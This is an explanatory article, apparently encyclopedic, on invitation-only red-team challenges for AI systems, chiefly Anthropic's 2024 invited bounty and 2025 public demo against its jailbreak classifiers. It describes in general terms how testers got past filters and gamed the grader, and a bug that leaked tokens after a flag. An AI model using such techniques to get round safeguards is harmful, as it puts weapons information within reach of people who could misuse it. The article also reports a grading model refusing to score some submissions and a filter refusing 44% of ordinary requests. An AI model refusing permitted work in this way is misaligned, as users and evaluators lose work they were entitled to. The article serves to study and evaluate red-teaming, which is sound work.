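# Invitation-only red-team challenges for AI systems

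## What an invitation-only red-team challenge is

In an invitation-only red-team challenge, an organisation selects people to try to make an AI system fail, usually for a reward. It gives them a fixed target, written rules and a time limit. AI developers, government bodies and security platforms run such challenges. Participants tend to come from computer security or from a field such as biology, where a failure could do serious damage. Organisers accept the effort of selection and a smaller group because they expect invited experts to find flaws that open bounties, public contests and automated tests miss. Whether the experts find them depends heavily on what the organiser counts as a flaw, what testers may do, how long they have and who is invited.

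Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the "red" in the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. American planners ran similar simulations during the Cold War, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began sending red teams against classified computer systems. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta complain that red teaming has become narrower in AI, where teams mostly look for flaws in a finished model, whereas military red teams questioned the assumptions behind a whole plan. Their complaint applies with some force to invitation-only challenges, because the organiser chooses the target before participants arrive.

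### The basic terms

A developer might train a chatbot not to help anyone build an explosive. Red teaming the chatbot can be as simple as a chemist spending an afternoon trying to get instructions for building one. If she disguises the request as part of a story and the chatbot answers, she has found a jailbreak, which is an input that makes a model give output its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is one attack strategy that works on all or nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. Her disguise would qualify if it also got the chatbot to answer the other nine questions on the developer's list of ten.

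Many developers add a classifier safeguard, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it classes as harmful. In the example, a filter would replace the chatbot's draft about explosives with a refusal. How well this works depends heavily on how the filter is connected to the model. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a public test of OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which ran with a filter called WildGuard. When the filter flagged a request, the system sent OLMo a second prompt telling it to refuse, with no guarantee that it would. The judges discovered only while reading reports that this setting was more permissive than they had expected. A tester's findings therefore apply to one system in one configuration, and may not apply to the same model elsewhere.

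The grader is the person, model or rubric used to decide whether an attack succeeded, such as a second chemist who checks whether the chatbot's answer would be useful in practice. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the grader counts as successful, so six successes in 200 attempts is a rate of 3%. The discovery rate is the number of serious flaws found per unit of testing effort, such as two separate flaws in 4,000 queries. Someone who repeats one known trick a thousand times can have a very high attack success rate without finding any new flaws.

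### Four formats

An organisation that wants outsiders to attack its system has roughly four ways of going about it.

| Format | Who may take part | How long | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open bug bounty | Anyone | A standing offer with no end date | Payment for the first valid report of a flaw within a published scope |
| Invitation-only challenge | People whom the organiser has invited or accepted on application | A set period | Usually a bounty or prize for reaching a stated goal |
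| Open competition | Anyone who registers | A set period, often days or weeks | Prizes or a ranking, scored by successful attacks |
| Contracted expert testing | A firm or named specialists | The term of the contract | A fee, whatever the testers find |

The scope in the first row is the list of systems and kinds of flaw on which the organiser will accept reports. Every format needs one. In an open competition, the organiser builds it into the tasks. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in September 2025 with open registration and eleven set challenges. In contracted testing, the client and the testers agree on the scope beforehand. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes external testers who include people with domain knowledge or experience in adversarial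 testing, academic groups and specialist organisations.

The formats also differ in price, though good comparisons are scarce. The US Department of Defense spent $150,000 on its first bug bounty, in 2016, with about half going to participants. It estimated that a similar audit by an outside firm would have cost $1 million. Both figures come from the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*. The estimate is the department's own, and an audit firm also examines and documents the parts of a system where it finds nothing wrong, which a bounty hunter has no reason to document.

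Some real programmes combine features from more than one row. The Pentagon's bounty ran only from 18 April to 12 May, and Fortune (2016) reported that the department would screen anyone who submitted a valid report, though they could decline the criminal background check. Private bug bounties are standing offers, like open bounties, but only invited researchers may take part.

"Invite-only" is a loose term. In AI testing it usually means that anyone may apply and the organiser then picks from the applicants. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, published in August 2024, called the new initiative invite-only but asked experienced security researchers, and people who had shown skill at jailbreaking, to apply by 16 August. People first decide whether to apply, which favours those who hear of the call and have weeks to spare, and the organiser then chooses among them based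 on whatever record they can show.

### How private bug bounties arose

In the early 1990s, software vendors often ignored people who found security holes in their products, or reported the finders to the authorities. Some finders began publishing the details on Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993. Bugtraq posts about Netscape's browser brought the company bad publicity, and in 1995 it responded with the first programme called a "bug bounty", according to *Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022). The programme had an initial budget of $50,000, and its one condition was that the flaws it paid for be kept from the public. Commercial programmes that bought flaws from hackers appeared in the early 2000s, according to *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018). Google started its own bounty only in 2010, and Facebook in 2011. Smaller firms joined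 once platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd offered to run bounties for them.

An offer open to everyone attracts many worthless reports that someone has to read. Bugcrowd received 37,227 submissions between January 2013 and June 2015, of which 7,958 were valid. A Bugcrowd vice-president told eWeek that 18% of reports in its public programmes were valid, compared with 36% in its invitation-only ones (*Vendors Finding Value in Bug Bounty Programs*, 2015).

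Bugcrowd sells both kinds of programme, so a study of its records by outsiders is better evidence than its own claims. *Platform Openness*, a working paper by Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer (2025), analysed submissions from 2012 to mid-2021. Some 92% of the programmes that never changed format were private. A report to a private programme had 1.8 times the odds of describing a new flaw as a report to a public one, and lower odds of being a duplicate or invalid. Much of this difference may reflect the researchers' experience. Those entering private programmes had on average nine times as many earlier unique finds as those entering public ones, so the comparison cannot show how much restricting access itself adds. Activity in private programmes also declined with age. When 86 of them opened to the public, the number of new flaws reported rose by about six a week on average, evidently because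 the invited researchers had left some unfound, although the increase soon faded.

Organisations also had reason to restrict participation when the target was sensitive. In 2016, the Pentagon opened its public websites to a large crowd of testers. In January 2017, it admitted eighty vetted researchers to test an internal mechanism for moving files between sensitive networks, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Hack the Pentagon* (2017).

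Privacy also suits companies that would rather not discuss their flaws. Wachs notes that non-disclosure agreements are common in private programmes and publication is rare. In *if your bug bounty program is private why do you have it* (2018), a researcher who had taken part in several objected to this secrecy, saying that participants often could not even mention that a programme existed. He thought private bounties were good for the platforms' income but otherwise harmful.

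AI developers adopted both the format and the platforms. By 2022 a few companies, including Twitter, had tried bounties for problems other than security bugs. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy organisation, examined these bounties in *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?* Anthropic was already running an invite-only bounty on its released models through HackerOne when it announced a new one in 2024. The new bounty targeted safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was starting small so that it could refine its process and answer submissions promptly.

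### Why AI flaws are harder to specify and verify

A software company can publish the scope of its bug bounty without revealing much. But a developer testing whether its filter stops help with biological weapons needs a list of questions the filter must block, and a good list would show an attacker what to ask. The grader also needs to know what a correct answer looks like, and that information is even more dangerous. Ahmad and colleagues count such information hazards among the risks of red teaming and call for strict control of access. Merely holding or submitting evidence that a model produces child sexual abuse material may also be a crime, as *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of twelve channels for reporting AI flaws, points out.

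Jailbreaks are also harder to reproduce than most software bugs. The same input to the same version of a program usually gives the same fault, but a language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Suppose a jailbreak works on 2% of attempts, each independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, so an attacker who tries a hundred times has about an 87% chance of succeeding. A developer who checks the report by trying the prompt ten times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Bozdemir and colleagues had the same problem when setting their contest tasks, because even the intended solution might not work every time. They graded by outcome and did not require a particular method.

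It is also not obvious what counts as a flaw. Longpre and colleagues define one as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects, but an implicit policy is open to interpretation. McGregor and colleagues discuss lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented. No attacker had exploited the model. The lawyers may have run into its ordinary error rate, or into a deeper defect that its developer ought to have disclosed, and only a clear statement of the model's purpose could settle which. McGregor and colleagues' own judges asked whether a reported flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. They seldom accepted a single bad answer, which could be a fluke of sampling, and wanted evidence of a pattern.

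Verification ends in a judgement about harm, which is less necessary in software security. If a tester reads a file without permission, that access proves the exploit works, but whether a paragraph of chemistry is harmful may depend on who asks and why. McGregor and colleagues add that the answer can change with the legal system and the culture, and that their panel had to consult specialists, including legal experts. Ahmad and colleagues describe a similar task at OpenAI, where staff must decide after each campaign which outputs an existing policy covers, and sometimes find that none does. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) concludes from such differences from software security that AI needs its own disclosure process.

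### One flaw, two routes

Imagine a tester who notices that a chatbot's safeguards weaken in very long conversations. About one attempt in fifty gets through.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a developer's public product and looks for an open bounty. The bounty may not cover it. Longpre and colleagues found that Google's bounty accepts three of four categories of prompt attack and directs content violations to other channels. If this developer also excludes them, she will not be paid. Even if the flaw is in scope, showing a pattern takes hundreds of attempts at forbidden content, which can get her account banned. Unless the developer offers safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test within stated rules, a prudent person stops after two or three successes and sends in the transcripts. The developer has no deadline for reviewing them. When its staff do, they try the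 prompt ten times, most likely see nothing and close the case. If they do confirm the flaw, she may still go unpaid because someone else reported it first. Ordinary users have access to the flaw throughout this process.

In an invitation-only red-team challenge, testers apply before they have found anything. An accepted tester might sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive an account on an unreleased version of the system, ten forbidden questions, and permission to attack as often as she likes for two weeks. She can then run hundreds of attempts and measure how often the safeguards fail. If she finds a weakness that works on seven of the ten questions, but the developer pays only for all ten, she has won nothing yet and spends her second week trying to get the other three answered. Whether the developer hears about the seven depends on whether it rewards, or at least requests, partial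 results. If she does report the weakness, the developer can fix it before release.

The same arrangement can hide the flaw. If the safeguards had failed only on questions about self-harm, a list limited to weapons would have given her no reason to test those. If she had thought of trying long conversations a day after the deadline, her account would already have been closed. And if a rival company's chatbot has the same weakness, the agreement she signed may forbid her from warning anyone at that company.

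## Anthropic's invited test of its jailbreak filters, 2024

The bounty that Anthropic announced in August 2024 is the best-documented invitation-only challenge for an AI system. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain how they chose the testers, graded submissions and estimated the hours spent, and they reprint many of their grading prompts. Nearly all of these researchers worked at Anthropic, so one company built the filter, ran the test and judged the result. Their main finding was that nobody produced a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 estimated hours of trying. That result may reflect the design of the test as well as the filter.

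### The target

Testers attacked the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, protected by two prototype classifiers. The first checked the user's request. The second checked the answer as the model generated it, estimating after each token (a word or part of a word) how likely the full answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off.

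Anthropic trained both classifiers largely on artificial examples. A language model generated them from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might permit an explanation of school chemistry and forbid advice on purifying a restricted chemical, for example. The team then made more examples by translating and rewording the originals and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Outside specialists, including the UK AI Safety Institute, tested other prototypes of the system.

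Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because they had in mind an attacker without scientific training who wants to build a weapon of mass destruction. That person would need detailed help with many steps and could not tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so a trick that worked on one question in ten would be of little use. A trained chemist who lacks a single step might need only one answer, and we can learn much less from the challenge about that kind of attacker.

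### Who took part

Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, all but six of whom came through its public announcement. It chose people for their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. Applicants described their jailbreaking experience and answered open-ended questions. Claude 3 Opus, another of Anthropic's models, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic admitted the highest scorers.

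Those invited included self-described newcomers, part-time hobbyists and full-time bounty hunters, along with university professors and contractors who tested language models for a living. Most had tried jailbreaking before, so the "invited experts" were mainly people with some skill at getting round a model's safeguards. The selection criteria did not include knowledge of chemistry or biology, although every question in the test concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

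Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 people, fewer than half of those invited, were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Someone could do that in a few minutes. The second condition would have done little to exclude people who used their free access for other things, though that seems to be its purpose. This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so a person who sent 15 everyday requests could expect six or seven refusals. The figure of 183 is best read as the number of people who tried the system.

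### Ten questions, one strategy

Each tester received ten forbidden questions and a description of how the safeguards fitted together. Anthropic chose questions that were not dangerous to reveal, which avoided one problem with publishing a scope. Testers could use any technique during the two-month test. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web summary of the same work, describes the goal as finding a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten questions.

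Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, scaled by the number of questions answered, so it would have paid the tester in the earlier example for her seven answers out of ten. Partial payment explains how Anthropic spent $95,000 on a challenge in which, by its own count, nobody reached the goal. Almost $3,000 of that went on a survey of the testers. The total comes to about $20 per estimated hour of testing, which is low for experienced security researchers, though some testers must have earned far more and many nothing.

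For most of the programme, a tester could submit a report, learn which of the ten answers had passed, and resubmit once. Sharma and colleagues call this conservative, since a real attacker without scientific training would get no such feedback. They have a point, but testers saw neither a score nor the list of things the grader was looking for. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the quality of submissions improved when Anthropic later handed out test questions with their grading rubrics. A real attacker also has no limit on attempts.

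### How the grader worked

To decide whether an answer was detailed enough to count, Anthropic compared it with one from a "helpful-only" model, a version without safeguards that was trained to answer everything, including harmful requests.

For each question, the team collected five answers from the helpful-only model. A language model listed the key phrases in each answer, grouped by topic, such as the duration of a step or the equipment for it. An answer typically yielded between 8 and 18 topics. The team then merged the five lists into one rubric and calculated α, the average number of rubric topics that a helpful-only answer covered. A tester's answer passed if it covered at least α/2 topics, rounded up.

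In one published example, the rubric for a question about a plant toxin had twelve topics, and answers from the unguarded, helpful-only model covered 9.2 of them on average. The passing threshold was half that average, or 4.6, so an answer could pass by covering five topics, less than half of the rubric.

Staff at HackerOne used Claude to grade submissions against the rubrics. Testers also had to supply plain-English versions of any disguised output and each message's ID number. If a report passed on at least two questions, Anthropic used the ID numbers to retrieve the original exchanges and graded them again. Nobody had to reproduce the attack, so jailbreaks that worked only some of the time could be verified, but a single lucky output could also count. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works reliably, and the bounty did not measure this.

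Anthropic's full grading procedure had one more stage, which it did not use in the bounty. In this stage, a language model used the original question, the answer and the rubric score to check whether the answer addressed the question. The team found that this reduced the number of harmless answers marked as harmful.

### Where "over 3,000 hours" comes from

The estimated number of hours already spent is part of the result because nobody claims that such a filter is unbreakable. Mrinank Sharma, who led the work, told MIT Technology Review that the question was how much effort a jailbreak would take, and that enough effort "deters a lot of people", according to *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* in Communications of the ACM.

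Testers did not clock in, so Sharma and colleagues worked from usage logs. They divided time into intervals of equal length and counted a tester as working throughout any interval in which that person sent at least one query. The estimated total is

total hours = *d* × *B*,

where *d* is the length of an interval in hours and *B* is the number of such intervals, added up over all testers. If *d* were half an hour, a person who sent one query at 10:05 and twenty more between 14:00 and 14:20 would count as having worked for an hour. A long interval credits people for thinking between queries, but also for going to lunch.

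To choose *d*, the team surveyed testers partway through the programme and took the value that best matched the total hours reported by the 69 respondents. Anthropic paid $50 for each response and told respondents that the payment did not depend on the hours they reported.

The team estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping: drawing many random samples from the survey responses and recalculating the answer each time. It then checked the method by fitting the model to 45 respondents and predicting the total for the other 24, repeating this with different splits. An ordinary 90% range was far too narrow, so the team widened it to span the 0.05th to the 99.95th percentile of the bootstrap results, which contained the reported total 90% of the time.

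The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and "over 3,000" refers to the bottom of that interval. Some queries probably came from scripts, but excluding those sent much faster than a person could manage changed the mean by less than 150 hours. A bigger worry is that people may overstate their hours, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge but the interval does not account for. If respondents typically reported three hours for every two they worked, the bottom of the interval would be about 2,200.

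Active testers averaged about 26 hours each over two months. Some will have done far more, but a total made up largely of short efforts is weaker evidence than the same total from a few people who kept going, because beginners repeat one another's early attempts. Cunningham and colleagues report that in one of Anthropic's later tests, the only attack that got the model to answer every question took 100 hours to find, by the tester's own account.

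### Results

Anthropic received 113 reports. Reviewers marked 17 as not applicable, and the team dropped nine more on subjects outside the test's scope and two earlier versions of resubmitted reports. Some of those nine may still have described real weaknesses. The detailed analysis covered the remaining 85 reports.

No report answered all ten questions at half detail, but nine reports answered more than six. Sharma and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, which required an answer to match the detail of a helpful-only answer, and no report met it on more than five questions. They also pooled each tester's reports, because an attacker can use several jailbreaks. Even then, no tester had fully detailed answers to more than six questions.

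Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition of "universal". The bounty required answers to all ten questions, whereas Sharma and colleagues' formal definition requires answers to "the vast majority" of questions in a domain. Cunningham and colleagues explain that by 2026, Anthropic was counting any attack that answered more than five of eight questions at half detail as a high-risk vulnerability. Any of the nine best reports that answered eight or more questions in 2024 would have met that standard. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak is true if success means answering all ten questions at half detail or most of them at full detail, but false if it means answering most of them at half detail.

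The result also depended on the choice of questions. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question at half detail, but only four answered the hardest, so at most four could have answered all ten. If all ten had been as easy as the easiest, the same attacks might well have produced a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues sensibly recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered, though this requires someone who knows what those questions are.

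### Testers beat the grader more often than the filter

Sharma and colleagues read the highest-scoring reports and found that most of the success came from weaknesses in the grading. Testers scored well by rewording a harmful question until it looked innocent, or by getting the model to write at great length. The answers covered topics on the rubric without explaining how to carry out the harmful task.

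For example, one submission for the question about the plant toxin covered eight of the twelve topics, above the pass mark of five, with a request that mentioned neither the toxin nor the plant. Another reached five by combining the answers to several general questions about laboratory methods. The grader counted technical vocabulary, much of which is the same whether the product is a poison or a food ingredient. The stage that Anthropic left out of the bounty, which checked whether the answer addressed the original question, might have caught some of these cases.

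Sharma and colleagues interpret this in the filter's favor. They argue that people attack the weakest part of a system, which here was the evaluation. They also note that the successes did not include several well-known universal jailbreaks, which ask openly for harmful content and work on unguarded models. If they are right, the nine best reports make the filter look weaker than it was.

The same fact also weakens the main result, because the time testers spent finding out what the grader would accept was not spent on attacks that would help a real weapon-maker. Their behavior was reasonable, since Anthropic paid for rubric topics. But an unknown share of the 4,720 hours went into attacking the grader, and nobody can say how the filter would have fared if testers had spent all of those hours attacking it.

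The judgement that the high-scoring answers were harmless is also Anthropic's own. It published a few examples with the sensitive details blacked out, which is proper but makes them hard for outsiders to assess. The answers may well have been useless to a novice, but the rubric was not designed to measure whether they would have been useless to someone who already knew the chemistry. Sharma and colleagues accept that it did not reliably separate general knowledge from usable instructions and may have erred in both directions.

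### Nobody was paid for full detail

Testers earned the full share of the bounty for a question once their answer had half the detail of an answer from a helpful-only model. After that, they had no reason to keep improving the answer instead of moving on to the next question.

This weakens the stricter results. No report gave fully detailed answers to more than five questions, but testers were working towards an easier goal. Sharma and colleagues say that testers might have found more powerful attacks with better incentives. The finding at half detail is stronger because testers were being paid to overturn it.

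Scaling the payment by the number of questions also had a drawback: it made a moderately good attack worth submitting for payment. Anthropic's later rounds changed both features. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extra payment for each answer that reached 75% of the unguarded model's detail, and higher payments for universal attacks than for narrow ones. The top reward rose to $25,000 in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* and later to $35,000.

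### The success that did not count

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced the problem to an implementation error in the software around the classifier. The output classifier worked, but instead of stopping as soon as it flagged an answer as harmful, the system could send the tester up to 128 more tokens, or roughly a hundred words of English.

Anthropic did not count this report as a success, reasoning that it revealed no flaw in the classifier. Excluding it is fair when measuring how well the classifier tells harmful text from harmless, but less fair when measuring whether an outsider could get forbidden information out of the system, since an attacker can exploit a failure in any component. "No universal jailbreak" therefore describes the classifiers, not the whole system that testers faced, which had a vulnerability until someone noticed it.

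This case is also the clearest sign in the exercise of what human testers can add. Anthropic's main automated evaluations gave the classifiers complete answers and recorded whether they flagged them. That kind of evaluation would have scored this classifier as correct, because it did flag the text. The fault lay in what happened after the flag, and a person found it by using the running system. An automated attack on the running system might have found it too, as might a careful engineer with a checklist. Sharma and colleagues conclude that developers should test the software around a classifier as well as the classifier itself, and this case supports that conclusion.

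### A filter that refused almost half of everything

A filter that refuses everything will stop every jailbreak, and Anthropic's prototype went partway toward this by refusing 44% of requests. Sharma and colleagues describe that rate as impractically high. They had set the filter's thresholds to prioritize robustness.

A filter that refuses nearly half of all innocent requests makes a tester's work much harder, because many attacks are disguised as innocent requests and the filter will stop a good many of those too. The 2024 result applies only to this prototype at these thresholds, which refused too many requests for any company to sell it as a product.

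Sharma and colleagues also built more practical versions of the filter. One raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but it covered only chemical weapons, and the team tested it with automated attacks, not with the invited testers. The paper's abstract mentions this result shortly after the 3,000 hours, which makes it easy to assume that both figures describe the same filter.

Another version used the improved methods on the bounty's own subject matter and refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. To assess it, the team took a random tenth of the queries from the bounty and replayed them. The replay also allowed a comparison of the different layers of defence:

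| System | Share of replayed queries that passed the grader |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, no safeguards | about 16% |
| Model with ordinary safety training | about 14% |
| The same model with an input classifier | 2% |
| The same model with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The improved version did better still. These figures are good evidence that the classifiers were far more effective than safety training alone. In the first row, however, a model with no safeguards gave a passing answer to only 16% of the queries. Testers had distorted their questions so heavily to get past the filter that even this model often did not give them what they wanted. That supports Anthropic's view that attackers lose useful detail when they evade the filter. The replay is also a limited test of the improved version, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, because testers had shaped those queries to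 beat a different filter and would adapt to a new one.

### From ten questions to a weapon

Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate what their results would mean for someone attempting a long scientific process. They imagine a project of *N* steps in which every step must succeed. With a fully detailed answer, the attacker completes a step 95% of the time, and with a half-detailed answer 50% of the time. Since the best tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, they assume that an attacker facing the filter has a 60% chance of full detail at each step and a 40% chance of half detail. The chance of completing a step is then

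0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77,

compared with 0.95 for someone using an unguarded model. Over 50 steps the gap becomes enormous. The unguarded attacker succeeds about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰), and the other about twice in a million attempts (0.77⁵⁰), which is some 36,000 times less often. Sharma and colleagues, who simulated the process and took the median, report a reduction of about 100,000 times.

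Sharma and colleagues present this as an illustration, and it should be treated only as one, because the result depends almost entirely on the attacker having one try at each step. Suppose the attacker can tell when a step has failed and may try it up to three times, with the same independent chance each time. The chance of getting through a step rises to 1 − 0.23³, or about 98.8%, and the chance of completing all 50 is about 54%, compared with about 99% for the unguarded attacker. The filter then reduces the chance of success by a factor of less than two, rather than tens of thousands. Real laboratory work falls somewhere between these cases, since some failures are obvious and inexpensive while others are neither, and Sharma and colleagues concede that non-experts could recover from some errors by asking further questions.

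Sharma and colleagues also warn that their testers represented only some of the people who might attack such a system, and that new techniques would appear. In February 2025, Anthropic made a filter of the same kind available to the public, and within a week one team had found a universal jailbreak.

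## The same kind of filter opened to everyone for a week, 2025

On 3 February 2025, Anthropic announced the results of its invited round and, in the same post, opened a second test to the public. Until 10 February, anyone could use a web page to try to get forbidden answers from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by a newer filter of the same type. Anthropic wanted to stress-test the filter under more realistic conditions and collect data before using it in its products. This was an open competition, although HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes it as an invitation to researchers.

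One team produced a universal jailbreak, which 183 invited testers had failed to do in two months. This is limited evidence that the crowd outperformed the selected group, because the two tests differed in nearly everything except the type of filter, and their results differed by only one universal jailbreak.

### Eight levels

Anthropic set eight questions about chemical weapons, presented as levels. A participant who got an answer could send it to an automated grader and learn almost at once whether it passed. The grader, Claude, again compared answers with those of a model without safeguards.

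Anthropic offered no prize at first. On 5 February, the third day, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants did on the sixth and seventh days, and two others passed level seven but not level eight. Anthropic reported a total of 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort.

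A participant could pass every level by using a different trick on each question, so Anthropic had to judge separately whether a jailbreak was universal. On 9 February Jan Leike, who works on safety there, announced that the first participant had passed every level and said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, as The Decoder (2025) reported. Four days later Anthropic announced that one entrant had found one. On 18 February it named the winners and credited the universal jailbreak to a two-person team, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova. It called another winner's attack borderline, because he had fed parts of the answer to the model on the last question and substantially changed the attack for some of the others. The remaining two winners used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne. Anthropic had advertised $30,000 in prizes but paid $55,000 so that all four winners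 received something.

Simon Willison, a software developer, had already criticised the goal of the invited round because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps in the protection (Willison, 2025). His criticism applies more strongly to the public demo. The invited testers had all ten questions from the start and could earn money for answering some of them, whereas the demo's advertised prizes required all eight. The demo's levels also seem to have opened in order, since the number of people who passed the first question equals the number who passed any. If so, someone whose attack would have worked on every question except the third would have been recorded as passing only two.

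### Errors in the grader and the website

Anthropic found that the automated grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for question four, presumably because it was a safety-trained model and the submissions were about chemical weapons. Most people affected ran the grader again. Anthropic estimated that a repaired grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions, and it regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped at level eight. The errors probably did not change the number of winners.

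On the first day, VentureBeat reported an interface bug that let some users advance through the levels without jailbreaking anything. The bug may have affected the lower levels, and the count of 339 could include a few of these users, though Anthropic examined the winning entries individually.

### Who counts as a participant

Anthropic's figures of 339 people and 3,700 hours cover only those who passed at least one question, whom it considered to have some jailbreaking experience. In all, 13,960 people used the demo, sending more than 800,000 chats and spending an estimated 10,000 hours or more. That is about 43 minutes each on average, compared with 11 hours for the smaller group.

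Neither total is quite comparable with the invited round's. Many of the 13,960 will have been curious visitors who left after a few refusals. The smaller total omits everyone who never passed a question, even a person who worked for twenty hours and should count in any measure of effort. The invited round counted testers as active whether or not any of their attacks worked. Leaving out the unsuccessful people makes the filter look easier to break per hour than it was.

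Even the 3,700 hours are approximate. Leike had already given the same figure, along with the same count of 300,000 messages, when he announced the first full clearance, before the demo closed. Either the later work added little or Anthropic reused an earlier estimate.

### The two rounds side by side

| | Invited round, 2024 | Public demo, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 405 people invited, nearly all chosen from applicants | Anyone |
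| Duration | Two months | One week |
| People counted | 183 active testers | 339 who passed a question, of 13,960 users |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700, or over 10,000 for all users |
| Filter | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Improved version that added 0.38 percentage points to refusals |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
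| Feedback | A list of the answers that passed, then one resubmission | An almost immediate verdict on each answer, with repeat attempts |
| Reward | Up to $15,000 per report, scaled by questions answered | $10,000 and $20,000 for the first to pass all eight |
| Best result | No report answered all ten | Four entrants passed all eight, one with a universal jailbreak |

The filter is probably the most important difference. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the one universal jailbreak as a break of the version that added 0.38 percentage points to refusals. Demo participants could therefore disguise a question as an innocent one, with a fair chance that the filter would let innocent questions through. The invited testers' filter blocked nearly half of innocent questions. The contrast was probably smaller than the gap between the two refusal rates, because Sharma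 and colleagues found that the improved filter's extra refusals were more noticeable on questions about chemistry, the subject of the demo.

The grader also helped public participants, who could change one detail, ask for a verdict and try again. Invited testers had to submit a whole report and then had one more chance. Anthropic left the filter unchanged all week, whereas in a product it could watch for users who kept triggering the filter and fix weaknesses as they appeared. Finally, a single strategy should work more easily on the public's eight questions, which covered one subject, than on the invited testers' ten, which covered four.

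The invited testers also had some advantages, chiefly two months to learn how the filter behaved and payment for partial success. Nobody can say how far these advantages offset the stricter filter. To isolate the effect of selecting testers, Anthropic would have had to give both groups the same filter, questions and grader.

The demo offers a fairer comparison with automated testing. Anthropic had already tested the improved filter against 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, some of them designed to get past classifiers. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against the unfiltered model and 4.4% of the time against the filtered one. Sharma and colleagues also reported that no single automated technique had got the filtered model to answer all ten of their test questions, which they took as a sign that the filter protected against universal jailbreaks. People found a universal jailbreak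 within a week of the demo's opening. However, the automated prompts were a fixed set, and an automated attacker that learned from its failures might have done better.

### How much one against zero can tell us

Suppose the two filters had been equally hard to break. How surprising would it be for the invited testers to find nothing?

The simplest assumption is that every hour of testing has the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak. The public demo produced one in about 3,700 hours, which puts that chance at about 1 in 3,700. The chance of going 4,720 hours without a find is then 3,699/3,700 raised to the power of 4,720, or about 28%.

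Statisticians call this a constant-rate or Poisson model. Engineers use it to estimate how often equipment breaks down, and a National Academies chapter on testing defence systems sets it out in that form. If finds occur at an average rate of λ per hour, the expected number in *T* hours is λ*T*, and the chance of seeing none is

P(none) = e^(−λ*T*).

Here λ*T* is 4,720/3,700, or about 1.28, and e^(−1.28) is again 28%. This is the chance that an invited group facing an equally breakable filter would find no universal jailbreak. The difference between one universal jailbreak and none is therefore weak evidence about which filter was stronger or which group was better.

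The answer changes a good deal with the definition of a find and the count of hours:

| What counts as a find | Finds in the demo | Chance of none in 4,720 hours, using 3,700 demo hours | The same, using 10,000 demo hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak | 1 | 28% | 62% |
| Universal or borderline | 2 | 8% | 39% |
| Any full clearance | 4 | 0.6% | 15% |

Counting all four winners in the bottom row compares an easier task with a harder one, under a different grader. Two of the four combined several jailbreaks, whereas a report to the invited programme had to answer all ten questions with one strategy. This weakens the evidence that the public filter was easier to break, even though that evidence looks strong, at least with the smaller count of hours.

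The 0.6% is also too low, because it assumes that four finds in 3,700 hours give the exact rate. A better calculation pools both rounds into 8,420 hours. If the filters were equally breakable, each of the four finds would have had a 3,700/8,420 chance of falling in the public round. The chance that all four did is that fraction to the fourth power, or about 4%. For the single universal jailbreak, the chance is 44%.

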